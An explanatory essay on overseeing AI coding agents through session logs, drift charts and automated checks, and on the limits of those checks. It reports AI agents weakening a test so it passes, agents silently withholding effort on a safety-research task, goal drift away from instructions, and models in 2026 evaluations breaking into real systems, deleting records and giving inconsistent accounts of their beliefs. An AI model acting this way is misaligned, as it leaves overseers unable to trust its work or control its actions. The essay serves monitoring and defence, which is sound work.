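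A person can also observe something correctly without passing it on. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that a team at OpenAI had already seen models communicating without authorisation in late May. By OpenAI's own account, nobody escalated the significance of this.

The engineer first restores the old limit in `test_invoice.py`, which makes the test fail again, as it should until someone fixes the fault in the invoice program. She then searches her earlier sessions for similar edits. To prevent a repeat, she can add a line to the project file that forbids changing a test to make it pass, and a hook that requires her approval whenever the agent edits an existing test.

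### The privacy of people whose sessions are read

A session log can contain much more than the agent's work. If the agent opened a file of passwords, the log includes them. If it ran tests on a copy of the customer database, the log may include names and addresses. The log also contains everything the engineer typed, including her mistakes and perhaps comments on a colleague's code.

Reading sessions at random is more intrusive than reading only flagged ones, but it is also fairer. In the example with 10,000 sessions, a person who reads 50 at random will usually open 49 or 50 where nothing was wrong. Reading only flagged sessions spares most people this intrusion, but then the company can't tell how common a problem is. Privacy can also limit how well anyone can check a monitor, as it did with the model's labels in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy.

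It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who want none kept. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless. It says it has caught several cases of someone using a stolen account or access key against its owner, and that it could do so only by comparing requests over time. Customers might well welcome this protection, but some have legal or contractual reasons for not wanting their data stored.

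Thirty days would also be too short for some searches. Anthropic found the January incident that August, in logs of its own tests that a 30-day limit would have deleted. One compromise is to delete the conversations early but keep a smaller record for longer, such as the list of tool calls and the changes to test files. That would be enough for the engineer to trace a weakened test back to its session.

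A company can also reduce the intrusion by using software to mask passwords and customer data before anyone sees the log. The reviewer can start with the flagged steps and open the rest of the session only if those steps leave a question unanswered. The system can also record who opened what.

Employees should know in advance that colleagues may read their sessions, and why. If managers also use the logs to judge productivity, some employees will move their work to tools the company doesn't log, where reviewers can't see it.

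## Detecting gradual drift across many sessions

The engineer's log review found that the agent had raised the permitted error from 0.01 to 1.00 in a single edit. If the agent had instead raised it by 25% each week, the first edit would have taken it to 0.0125, which a reviewer could easily accept as room for rounding. After 17 weeks the permitted error would have been 0.44, and the test would have accepted an invoice total that was wrong by 0.40.

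A guardrail that judges each edit separately would miss this. If it blocks any edit that raises a limit by more than half, it allows all 17 edits, because each raises the limit by only 25%. A stricter threshold would block honest corrections more often and still miss a slower drift. Comparing the limit with its value at the start of the year works better. With the same threshold of one half, the guardrail would block the second edit, which puts the limit 56% above the original.

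This comparison is easy because the limit is one number in a known place. If the agent weakens the tests in a different way each week, there is no single number in the code to compare. The engineer can still measure the effect with mutation testing, which means putting 20 known faults, one at a time, into a copy of the program and counting how many the tests catch. If the count falls from 18 to 11 over a few months, the tests have become weaker, whichever edits were responsible.

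Drift can develop in three places, and each calls for a different comparison:

| Where drift develops | What changes | What to compare |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Within a long session | The history that the model reads before each step | Behaviour early and late in the session |
| From one session to the next | The model, its instructions or the notes it saves | Random samples from different weeks |
| In permissions | The rules that let actions run without a prompt | The settings now and some months ago |

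### Drift within a long session

A model's input at each step includes the session's history, so its earlier actions can influence its later ones. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. An agent received a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and traded shares over several simulated quarters. Emails and news articles pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an order to switch.

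The drift score compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. A score of 0 meant no drift, and 1 was the maximum. The researchers ran four models, each with 20 random variations. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced the drift significantly in every case.

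In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. They drifted more by failing to sell shares they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. A guardrail that checks tool calls can't catch a missed sale, because there is no call to check.

Length alone didn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random sentences, agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

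Newer models do much better on the same kind of test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) ran a version of the trading simulation with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from small fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 steps under pressure. Results from long coding runs are also somewhat reassuring. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian et al., 2026), agents built browser games in runs that averaged about 1,000 model calls, and they rarely lost track of the goal.

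But text in a project can still lead a coding agent to break its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 coding tasks in a row and one rule, stored in the project's instruction file. In one test, the rule was to save time by using a stored login instead of checking it again. The code's comments contained arguments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the session went on, and in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

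The agents mostly drifted toward security and privacy, which many users would welcome. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which moved away from protecting personal data when comments argued that the data was more useful without protection. Either way, the agent stopped following a rule that was still in its instructions.

### What changes early in a session

Drift doesn't always build up slowly. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex, donated by 29 people. At various points they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then threw the copy away, so the questions couldn't affect the session itself. One question asked for the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model tends to answer that it has no preferences.

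Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one very long session. They had another model score each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to an assistant's usual tone, then compared the scores with those from a conversation of the same length filled with meaningless text. For 17 of the 23 models, the real history changed the average score by at least 0.3 points.

Across the 57 sessions, the change was already present a tenth of the way through and then shrank slightly. Replacing older history with a summary made almost no difference, with an average change of 0.03 points across 169 summaries. Restating the expected behaviour in a short exchange restored the usual tone, but other kinds of reminder worked about as well.

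The main judging model found an average drop of 0.165 points across the sessions, but when Ding and colleagues used five judging models, some found a drop and others a rise. The test measured tone, which is weak evidence of whether an agent will delete a branch. When agents continued the same coding task, the real history helped them fill in their tool calls correctly, probably because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

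The engineer could copy a long session at several points and ask each copy which files it may not change. If the early copies name the secrets file and the later ones don't, the agent has lost the instruction. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the agent will follow the instruction, because some of Menon and colleagues' agents recognised the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

### Drift from one session to the next

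Starting a new session clears the history and any drift that depends on it, but other sources of change remain. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several that can arise after a system goes into use, including user requests and feedback, the model, its tools and the documents it retrieves. Saved notes can change sessions gradually, whereas a supplier's update can change all of them on the same day.

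Menon and colleagues' main experiment shows that one agent can pass drift to another. They gave newer models a 30-step history in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had drifted from its goal, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted drift on their own, but with this history they generally moved further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal. In a longer version that involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps.

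The effect depends on the task. When the researchers had agents put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most agents recovered from the inherited history. The researchers also used only one drifted history in the trading experiment, and they gave the new model all of it. A short note saved by last week's session might have less influence, or more if the agent treats it as an instruction.

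A note such as "The invoice test is unreliable, so allow a wider margin" is a likely source of trouble for the engineer. The agent could write it by honest mistake in one session and then repeat the mistake in every later one. She can keep the notes under version control, read the changes each week and delete any that relax a rule she never relaxed herself. When she switches to a new model, she can also run a few old tasks with and without the saved notes. If the agent weakens tests only when it has the notes, they are probably the cause.

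### Drift in the permissions people grant

Agents can also gain freedom because users stop asking to be consulted. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created an allow rule for shell commands, and that the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Each rule may be a reasonable response to a prompt the user has approved many times, but together the rules can remove most of the checks.

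Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. If both figures are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who created a rule created one that lets almost anything run.

The growth doesn't prove that individual users are becoming less careful. A rule stays in the settings until someone deletes it, so the number of people with one tends to rise even if their habits stay the same. New users may also have different habits from earlier ones.

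The broad rules that auto mode sets aside stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. If an engineer leaves auto mode to approve each production command herself, a forgotten rule for Python lets every Python command run without a prompt.

Drift in permissions is the easiest kind to detect because the permissions are written down. A script can compare the settings file with last month's copy and list every new allow rule. It can also check the session logs for rules that no command has needed recently. Someone who knows the work then decides which rules to delete.

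### Adding up small weekly changes

Drift across sessions is harder to see when it affects only a small share of them. Suppose a company takes a random sample of 200 sessions each week and records the share in which the agent weakened a test. A script can pick out the sessions that changed a test file, so a reviewer has to judge only those. The share is normally 2%, but it starts to rise by 0.25 percentage points a week. (These numbers are invented.)

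A simple alarm uses a fixed limit. Even if the true share stays at 2%, the share in the sample will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of that variation) of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about 0.99 points. A common choice is a limit three standard deviations above the normal level, called a three-sigma limit, which gives 2 + 3 × 0.99, or about 5%. The share reaches this limit in week 13.

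The fixed limit ignores everything before the current week. A cumulative-sum chart, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces to work by Page in 1954, adds up the small excesses instead. It needs three numbers:

- The **target** is the normal share, here 2%.
- The **allowance** is an amount that the chart subtracts each week so that small chance variations don't build up, here 0.5 points.
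- The **alarm level** is the running total at which someone investigates, here 4 points.

Each week, the company takes the share in the sample, subtracts the target and the allowance, and adds the result to the running total. If the total would fall below zero, it becomes zero. In symbols, with *x* as this week's percentage:

new total = max(0, old total + *x* − 2 − 0.5)

If every sample matched the true share exactly, the chart would look like this:

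| Week | Share in sample | Excess over target | Excess minus allowance | Running total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 2.00% | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.25% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.00% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 3.50% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 3.75% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 4.00% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5.25 |

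The total passes 4 in week 9, four weeks before the share reaches the fixed limit.

The allowance depends on the size of the change the company wants to catch. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for counts. The weekly amount to subtract is (*d* − *a*) / ln(*d*/*a*), where *a* is the acceptable average count and *d* is the count to detect. In a sample of 200, a rise from 2% to 3% means going from 4 sessions to 6, so the formula gives 2 / ln(1.5), or about 4.9. Rounded to 5, that is one session (0.5% of the sample) above the target of 4.

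### How chance affects the alarm

Real samples don't match the true share exactly. In week 5, for example, the true share is 3%, so a sample contains 6 affected sessions on average, but 3 or 9 wouldn't be surprising. A run of high counts can set off the alarm early, and a run of low ones can delay it.

Working through the probabilities for random samples gives a more realistic comparison:

| Chance of an alarm by the end of | Cumulative-sum chart | Fixed limit |
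| :- | :- | :- |
| Week 5 | 14% | 17% |
| Week 8 | 66% | 53% |
| Week 9 | 82% | 66% |
| Week 10 | 92% | 78% |

The cumulative-sum chart is still better, but its four-week lead shrinks considerably. The fixed limit often gives an alarm before week 13 because a single unlucky sample can reach 5% while the true share is still below that. The chart also gives fewer false alarms. If the true share stayed at 2%, the chart would give one about every 185 weeks on average, compared with every 134 weeks for the fixed limit.

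The cumulative-sum chart helps most when the share rises a little and stays there. The textbook chapter compares this method with the fixed limit for a normal count of 4, using a slightly higher alarm level. After a lasting rise to 6, which would be 3% of 200 sessions, its cumulative-sum chart takes about 10 samples to give an alarm and the fixed limit takes 23. After a sudden jump to 10, the fixed limit is slightly faster. According to the chapter, people often use both, which would suit a company that expects slow drift but also worries about a bad model update.

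Both methods depend on a correct target. If the normal share were actually 2.5%, the textbook's chart would give a false alarm about every 30 weeks. A company should therefore estimate the target from several weeks of sessions and read some of them closely, because if the drift has already begun when the chart starts, the drifted behaviour will be counted as normal.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found two problems with alarms within long conversations. Performance began to decline at the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. A cumulative-sum rule tuned on one model and applied unchanged to two others also detected only 6 of 18 conversations with deliberate drift on one and 1 of 18 on the other. A company that changes its model should therefore recheck its target and alarm level.

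### Deciding what to count and what an alarm means

Software can run such a chart for years, provided that someone has named the quantity to track and can label it reliably. In Saebo and colleagues' experiment, each rule concerned something that a text search could find in the code, such as a particular login check. They found the search more reliable than a model that judged whether the agent had broken the rule on purpose. The model's task was harder, because it had to recognise intent rather than a missing line of code.

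Reviewers need a clearer definition of "weakened a test" to label it consistently. One possible definition is "The test now accepts a result that it used to reject, and the user didn't ask for this." Exam boards have the same problem with essays. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a scoring guide that asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with details that "clearly support" the argument. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this kind improved agreement between scorers by up to 30%.

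The chart can work with imperfect labels as long as the error rates stay the same. If a model wrongly labels one harmless session in a hundred as a weakened test every week, the chart's target already includes those errors. Missed cases do more damage, because a model that detects only half of the weakened tests also halves the apparent rise, which delays the alarm.

A chart can only show drift in things that someone is counting. Few people would have thought to count notes to "the reviewer", for example, before Anthropic noticed them in a model's code. People are more likely to notice changes like this if they read sessions without a checklist. One way to do this is to give a reader two undated sessions on similar tasks, one recent and one from six months ago, and ask what differs. If several readers mention the same difference, the company can define it, search the old logs for it and add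 it to the chart.

People also have to decide what an alarm means. Suppose 10% of sessions involve edits to tests, and the agent weakens a test in one fifth of those, or 2% of all sessions. If the company starts a large project to update its tests, and sessions with test edits rise to 20% of the total, the overall share rises to 4% even though the agent behaves exactly as before. A second chart covering only sessions with test edits would stay level, showing that the increase came from the change in the mix of sessions.

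Even a real change in behaviour can be legitimate. For example, agents may be right to remove tests because the company dropped support for an old product, or to widen limits because of a new rounding rule. A script can list the affected tests, but someone who knows about the decision has to judge whether the edits follow from it. If nobody can point to such a decision, the company should treat the change as drift.

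The chart can help the reviewer find the cause. In the example, the running total was last at zero in week 3, so the reviewer should look for anything that changed around then, such as a model update, a new line in the project file or a saved note. A record of every change to models and instructions makes this search much faster. The average share since week 3 is about 3.4%, which is a rough measure of the problem's size.

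According to the textbook chapter, adjusting a process in response to false alarms makes its results more variable. For instance, an unnecessary instruction added after a false alarm could make an agent refuse legitimate test edits. It is better to confirm the cause before changing the process, unless the possible harm is serious enough to justify stopping the agents in the meantime.

After the fix, the company can restart the chart at half the alarm level, in case the fix didn't work. In the textbook's example, the chart then detects a rise from 4 to 6 after an average of 6 samples instead of about 10.

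### Drift in the reviewers' own standards

The people who label the sessions can drift too. Suppose the true share of weakened tests doubles from 2% to 4%, while reviewers slowly get used to loose tests and come to recognise only half of them. They will record 2% throughout, and the chart will never raise an alarm. If reviewers instead become stricter, the chart can show a rise that isn't there.

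Exam boards have dealt with drift in scoring for decades. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished scorers who move away from the agreed standard during one session from those who apply different standards in different sessions. A log reviewer could likewise become less strict over a long afternoon or over a year.

The usual test for drift is to have people score old work again. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes how exam boards rescore answers from an earlier occasion. The answers haven't changed, so a consistent difference in the scores must come from a change in the scoring.

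A company can do the same with session logs:

1. Choose about 40 old sessions, including clear cases, borderline ones and harmless ones, and keep the original verdicts and reasons.
2. Every three months, mix them into the normal queue without the original verdicts, so that reviewers don't know which sessions are part of the test.
3. Compare the new verdicts with the old ones, and count the changes in each direction.

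The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose 10 of the 40 verdicts change. If five become stricter and five more lenient, the reviewers are inconsistent on difficult cases, but their overall standard has probably stayed the same. If nine become more lenient and one stricter, the standard has probably shifted. A split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely.

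The overall rate of agreement can hide such a shift. If reviewers now miss a fifth of weakened tests but still judge every harmless session correctly, their new verdicts will match the old ones 90% of the time when half of the old sessions contain a weakened test, and 99.6% of the time when only 2% do. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that simple agreement rates can mislead, depending on how people choose the old work, and that reweighting the results can correct the expected rate. The simplest precaution is to report missed problems and false alarms separately.

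Exam boards also check scorers while they work. The boards mix answers that experts have already scored into the normal pile and compare the scorers' marks with the experts', as the Center for Assessment describes. A company can add a few sessions that experts have already judged to its reviewers' queue each week, which would reveal a lapse sooner than a test every three months. It will need to replace some sessions in the set over time, because reviewers may start to recognise them and because agents' work changes.

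If a model does the labelling, it needs the same test whenever the supplier updates it or someone edits its instructions. The company can run the old and new versions on the same sessions for a while. If the new version finds more weakened tests, the company has to adjust the target before it continues the chart.

The old verdicts aren't always right. Reviewers may have learned to spot a kind of weakening they used to miss, or the company may have deliberately adopted a stricter rule. In either case, someone should record the new standard and relabel the old sessions under it. Otherwise, the chart will compare this year's sessions with a target based on last year's rule.

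## Misaligned behaviour that no automated check can decide

A drift chart works only after someone has defined what counts as a weakened test. Difficulties like this can lead to a stronger claim, that no automated check could ever decide some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The claim covers several different problems, and a person can solve some of them but not others:

| Why a check fails | Example | Can a person decide it? |
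| :- | :- | :- |
| It has to decide too early, or from a single session | Whether the agent will run the tests | Yes, but so can software that has a deadline or several sessions to compare |
| No method works for every program | Whether a script will ever change `.env` | No better than software, as far as anyone has shown |
| The deciding fact isn't in the record | Whether "old branches" included those on the server | Yes, by asking whoever knows |
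| Nobody has settled the standard | Whether rewriting a test is a fair repair | Only someone with the authority to settle it |
| The question is about motive | Whether an agent believed its own excuse | Only in part, by experiment |

### Checks that can only stop the agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a check can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it. Such a check has to decide before each step whether to halt the program, using only the steps so far in that run, so its decision can't depend on how the run ends or on what happens in other runs.

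This means it can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks the rule reaches a point where the rule is broken for good, whatever the program does next. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule, then σ has a finite beginning τ such that every run that starts with τ also breaks it. Rules of this form are called safety properties, and each requires that something never happens.

"The agent never edits the secrets file" is a safety property, because no later step can undo a violation. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is not, because however long the agent has gone without running them, it could still do so next. A check that halts the agent at any point could therefore be stopping it too early.

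Most guardrails refuse a single tool call and let the session continue instead of halting it, but they still have to decide based only on what has happened in the session so far.

Schneider's result is an upper limit on what a check can enforce, and a check can't enforce every safety property within that limit. For example, "The agent never deletes a branch that a colleague still needs" is a safety property, but a check couldn't enforce it without information about what the colleague needs.

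### When the agent leaves something out

An automated check can detect that an agent has omitted an action if the action has a deadline. "The agent never reports that it has finished before running the tests" is a safety property, because once the agent reports without a test run, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A hook that fires when the agent tries to stop can look for the test command in the log and send the agent back to work if it is missing.

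Some deadlines are set as a time of day or a number of minutes, as in "Tell the engineer within ten minutes if a backup fails." If the agent does nothing, it makes no tool call to trigger a hook, so the check needs its own timer. The check also has to send the alert itself, because halting the agent after ten minutes wouldn't tell the engineer that the backup failed.

Deadlines work well for steps that leave a trace, but an agent's effort is much harder to check. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's August Risk Report, describes an experiment in which agents stopped doing part of their task without anyone noticing. Anthropic had asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook, and a program scored the datasets they submitted.

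One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research but decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the refusals.

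A guardrail would have had nothing to block, because polishing a known method is reasonable in such a project. A deadline such as "try at least one new method each day" would have helped only a little. It can be checked if someone can define "new", but an agent could meet it with a half-hearted attempt. The output alone doesn't show whether an agent searched hard and found nothing or didn't search at all.

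In this case the agents had written down their decision, so a program that searched the notebook for refusals could have raised an alarm on the first day. The blog post warns that future agents might not record their reasons. A reviewer would then have to compare the agent's work with what other agents or people achieve on the same task, and could conclude only that the agent had probably held back.

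### Rules about many runs

Schneider's result concerns rules that apply to each run separately, but some rules can't be applied that way. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Schneider studied rules about sets of runs, which they named hyperproperties. A limit on the average response time is one example, because a single slow response doesn't break it.

Another example is a rule about secrecy. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and can read private staff notes about the customers, but the company doesn't want the notes to influence the replies. It's often impossible to tell from one reply whether they did, because a cool reply might be due to the notes or to the customer's email. The company can instead run the agent twice on the same email, with different notes each time, and compare the replies.

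A model's replies vary by chance, so the company needs many runs to tell whether the notes affect them. One pair of runs could prove a violation by an ordinary program, because its replies would differ only if the notes mattered. If the agent offers a refund in 30 of 50 runs with friendly notes and 12 of 50 with hostile ones, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

Software can make this comparison at far lower cost than a person, though a guardrail that judges one session at a time can't. People still need to choose what to vary and decide how much difference is acceptable. The same method can test whether an agent behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Detecting drift also requires looking across many runs.

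### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different argument against automated checks comes from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

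The same reasoning applies to a program's effects on files. Suppose someone had a perfect checker that could read any script and decide whether running it would ever change `.env`. The following steps show why this is impossible:

1. Take any program P.
2. Write a script that first runs P inside a simulation, where P can't touch any real files, and then changes `.env`.
3. This script changes `.env` if P finishes, and never does if P runs forever.
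4. The perfect checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

This matters for agents because a guardrail may have to judge a script an agent has written before the agent runs it. But the theorem rules out much less than it may seem to.

It rules out a checker that is always right and always gives an answer. A cautious checker can still stop every harmful script by blocking any script it can't verify, though it will also block some harmless ones. For example, it might approve only scripts that contain no commands for writing files and start no other programs.

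The theorem also doesn't apply to a bounded question. Software can answer "Will this script change `.env` within ten minutes, starting from these files?" by running the script on a copy of the project for ten minutes. The result may differ in the real project if the script depends on something that changes, such as the time or a web page, but that is a practical problem with testing on a copy.

An automated check can often enforce a rule without predicting what a script will do. For example, a sandbox can let a script start and refuse access if it tries to open `.env` for writing, even if nobody could have known in advance whether it would. Safety properties are useful because the check only has to recognise the forbidden step when the script attempts it.

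The theorem applies to a human reviewer who follows a fixed procedure, just as it does to a program. Nobody has shown that a person can decide every case, though some philosophers have argued that human insight goes beyond any procedure. Suppose an agent writes a script that searches the whole numbers for one with some rare property, and changes `.env` if it finds one. If mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, the engineer can't say whether the script will change `.env`.

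Undecidability is also rarely the reason an agent's action is hard to judge. For example, the effect of a command to delete `login-old` is clear, but it can be hard to tell whether the user wanted it deleted.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Anthropic describes an incident from its log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The session log would contain the request, the list and the command, but nothing in it would show which branches the user meant.

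A better classifier can't solve this. In a hypothetical group of 100 users who type the same request in the same circumstances, suppose 70 want to delete only the branches on their own machines. A check that always blocks the deletion of remote branches is wrong for the other 30, and one that always allows it is wrong for the 70. Because the check receives the same record every time, it can't distinguish between the users, so even the best possible check will be wrong for about 30 of them.

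A person reviewing the log has the same limit, unless she made the request or can ask whoever did. Stating the scope helped the classifiers so much in Yang and colleagues' experiment because it added the missing fact to the record.

Some missing facts are available in another system. In a second case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. The job could have belonged to someone else. The cluster usually records who started each job, so a hook can look up the owner without involving a person. If the user has two jobs with similar names, the lookup may not show which one they meant.

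Automated checks can also lack the facts they need to judge an agent's actions on websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. Browser agents routinely fill in forms, so a check that receives only the click and the page may not be able to tell a submission the user wanted from one they didn't.

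If only the user knows what they meant, someone has to ask them, preferably before the deletion, when "Do you mean the branches on the server as well?" takes a few seconds to answer. After losing a branch, the user may sincerely misremember their intention as narrower than it was. The agent can also avoid the problem by deleting only the local branches, which the request clearly covers, then listing the remote ones and letting the user choose.

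Sometimes the user has no answer ready because they never thought about the remote branches. Asking is still useful, but the user then has to decide, and no search of logs or memories could have found a decision they hadn't yet made.

### When nobody has settled the standard

Suppose the engineer's program adds up an invoice with three lines of 1.114 each. The total is 3.33 if the program rounds each line before adding, and 3.34 if it rounds only the sum. The test passes only if the total is 3.33, but the program returns 3.34, so the agent changes the test to require 3.34.

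Even though the log contains every relevant detail, including both calculations, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether this is a fair repair or a weakened test. The user can say that she wanted the tests to pass and the invoices to be correct, but that doesn't help if the company has never chosen a rounding method. Two careful reviewers could then disagree without either making a mistake.

A reviewer can tell whether a disagreement comes from a missing fact or an unmade decision by asking what would settle it. Sometimes looking up a fact would be enough, such as the rounding method in a customer's contract. If the reviewers agree on all the facts and still disagree, someone with the authority to decide has to choose. For invoices, this might be the head of finance. The engineers could vote on a method, but they may have no right to decide how the company bills its customers.

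Once the head of finance has decided, automation can handle much of the problem. A program can test the rule "Round each line before adding", and a classifier can compare later edits with it. The company then needs a person mainly for new questions, and needs one less as it writes its answers down.

The agents that stopped looking for new methods are harder to judge. Anthropic found their refusals troubling because the agents had withheld effort on safety research. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic should want Claude to go along with the task, which was to invent new ways of making models misaligned. He thinks the episode was probably a failure of process, perhaps combined with a failure of trust, and not a failure of alignment.

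More logs wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because both sides accept the same account of what happened. But they agree on part of the standard, since Mowshowitz also considers it dangerous for a model to hold back silently and says it should refuse openly. A company can therefore enforce open refusal, for instance by requiring every agent to list any part of the task it declined, while someone with authority decides which tasks an agent may decline.

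A classifier can apply a definition of misalignment, but someone has to choose the definition first, and it is open to dispute. According to Mowshowitz, the Risk Report counts a process inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Mowshowitz would add that the person must find the process unjustified on reflection, since there can be good reasons to break a rule.

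### Motive and the 2026 incidents

The Risk Report also states in its definition that misaligned computation need not be observable. If misalignment happens inside the model, two sessions with identical logs could differ in whether the model was misaligned. Neither an automated check nor a human reviewer could tell them apart from the logs alone.

This became a practical problem for Anthropic in 2026. The company was testing its models' security skills with exercises built by an outside firm, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's system. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that three models had gained unauthorised access to real systems:

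- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a real company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost contact with its target when the target shut down automatically. It went looking for the target and broke into a system that belonged to someone else.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

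Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work.

Anthropic at first accepted the models' claim that they had believed they were in a simulation, but withdrew that interpretation in September. If the claim was true, the main remedy was to fix the test environment, but if the models had seen the danger and carried on anyway, their training also needed to change. The actions in the log were consistent with either explanation, so Anthropic's researchers ran experiments to distinguish between them. They concluded that the behaviour combined biased reasoning with recklessness.

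### How Anthropic investigated the models' beliefs

When other copies of Mythos 5 read each tool result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled results that way for only about 1% of its actions. The model was therefore well able to interpret the evidence, but something in the long session had biased its reading.

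The researchers then used resampling, which meant restarting the model from a chosen point in the log, changing something it had just read, and recording what it did next. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, they added signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without the added signs. If believing it was in a simulation had made the model willing to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

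The belief still had some effect. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of runs. It seems to have avoided harm it was certain about while accepting a considerable risk of harm. That fits recklessness better than an honest mistake or a wish to do damage.

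Asking the model directly was less informative, because its answers depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. Some of these answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of one belief.

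Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. At 234 points, Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's output suggested that the surroundings were real. However, these tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive on its own. For the model's answers to questions, the tool's output sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this might only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing.

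The method worked better for Opus 4.7, which had written openly that the target was real. When the researchers added a business record showing that the company had existed for years, the model acted against it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. They then added a notice that access was not permitted, and the share fell to 23%. With a direct instruction from the operator, it fell to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether the company was real.

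The internal research model had stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but it might easily have carried on, so this is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems. When the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It never did when they replaced the real name with a fictional one, so the name mattered. Given an instruction explaining how to end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every run within four turns of losing its target.

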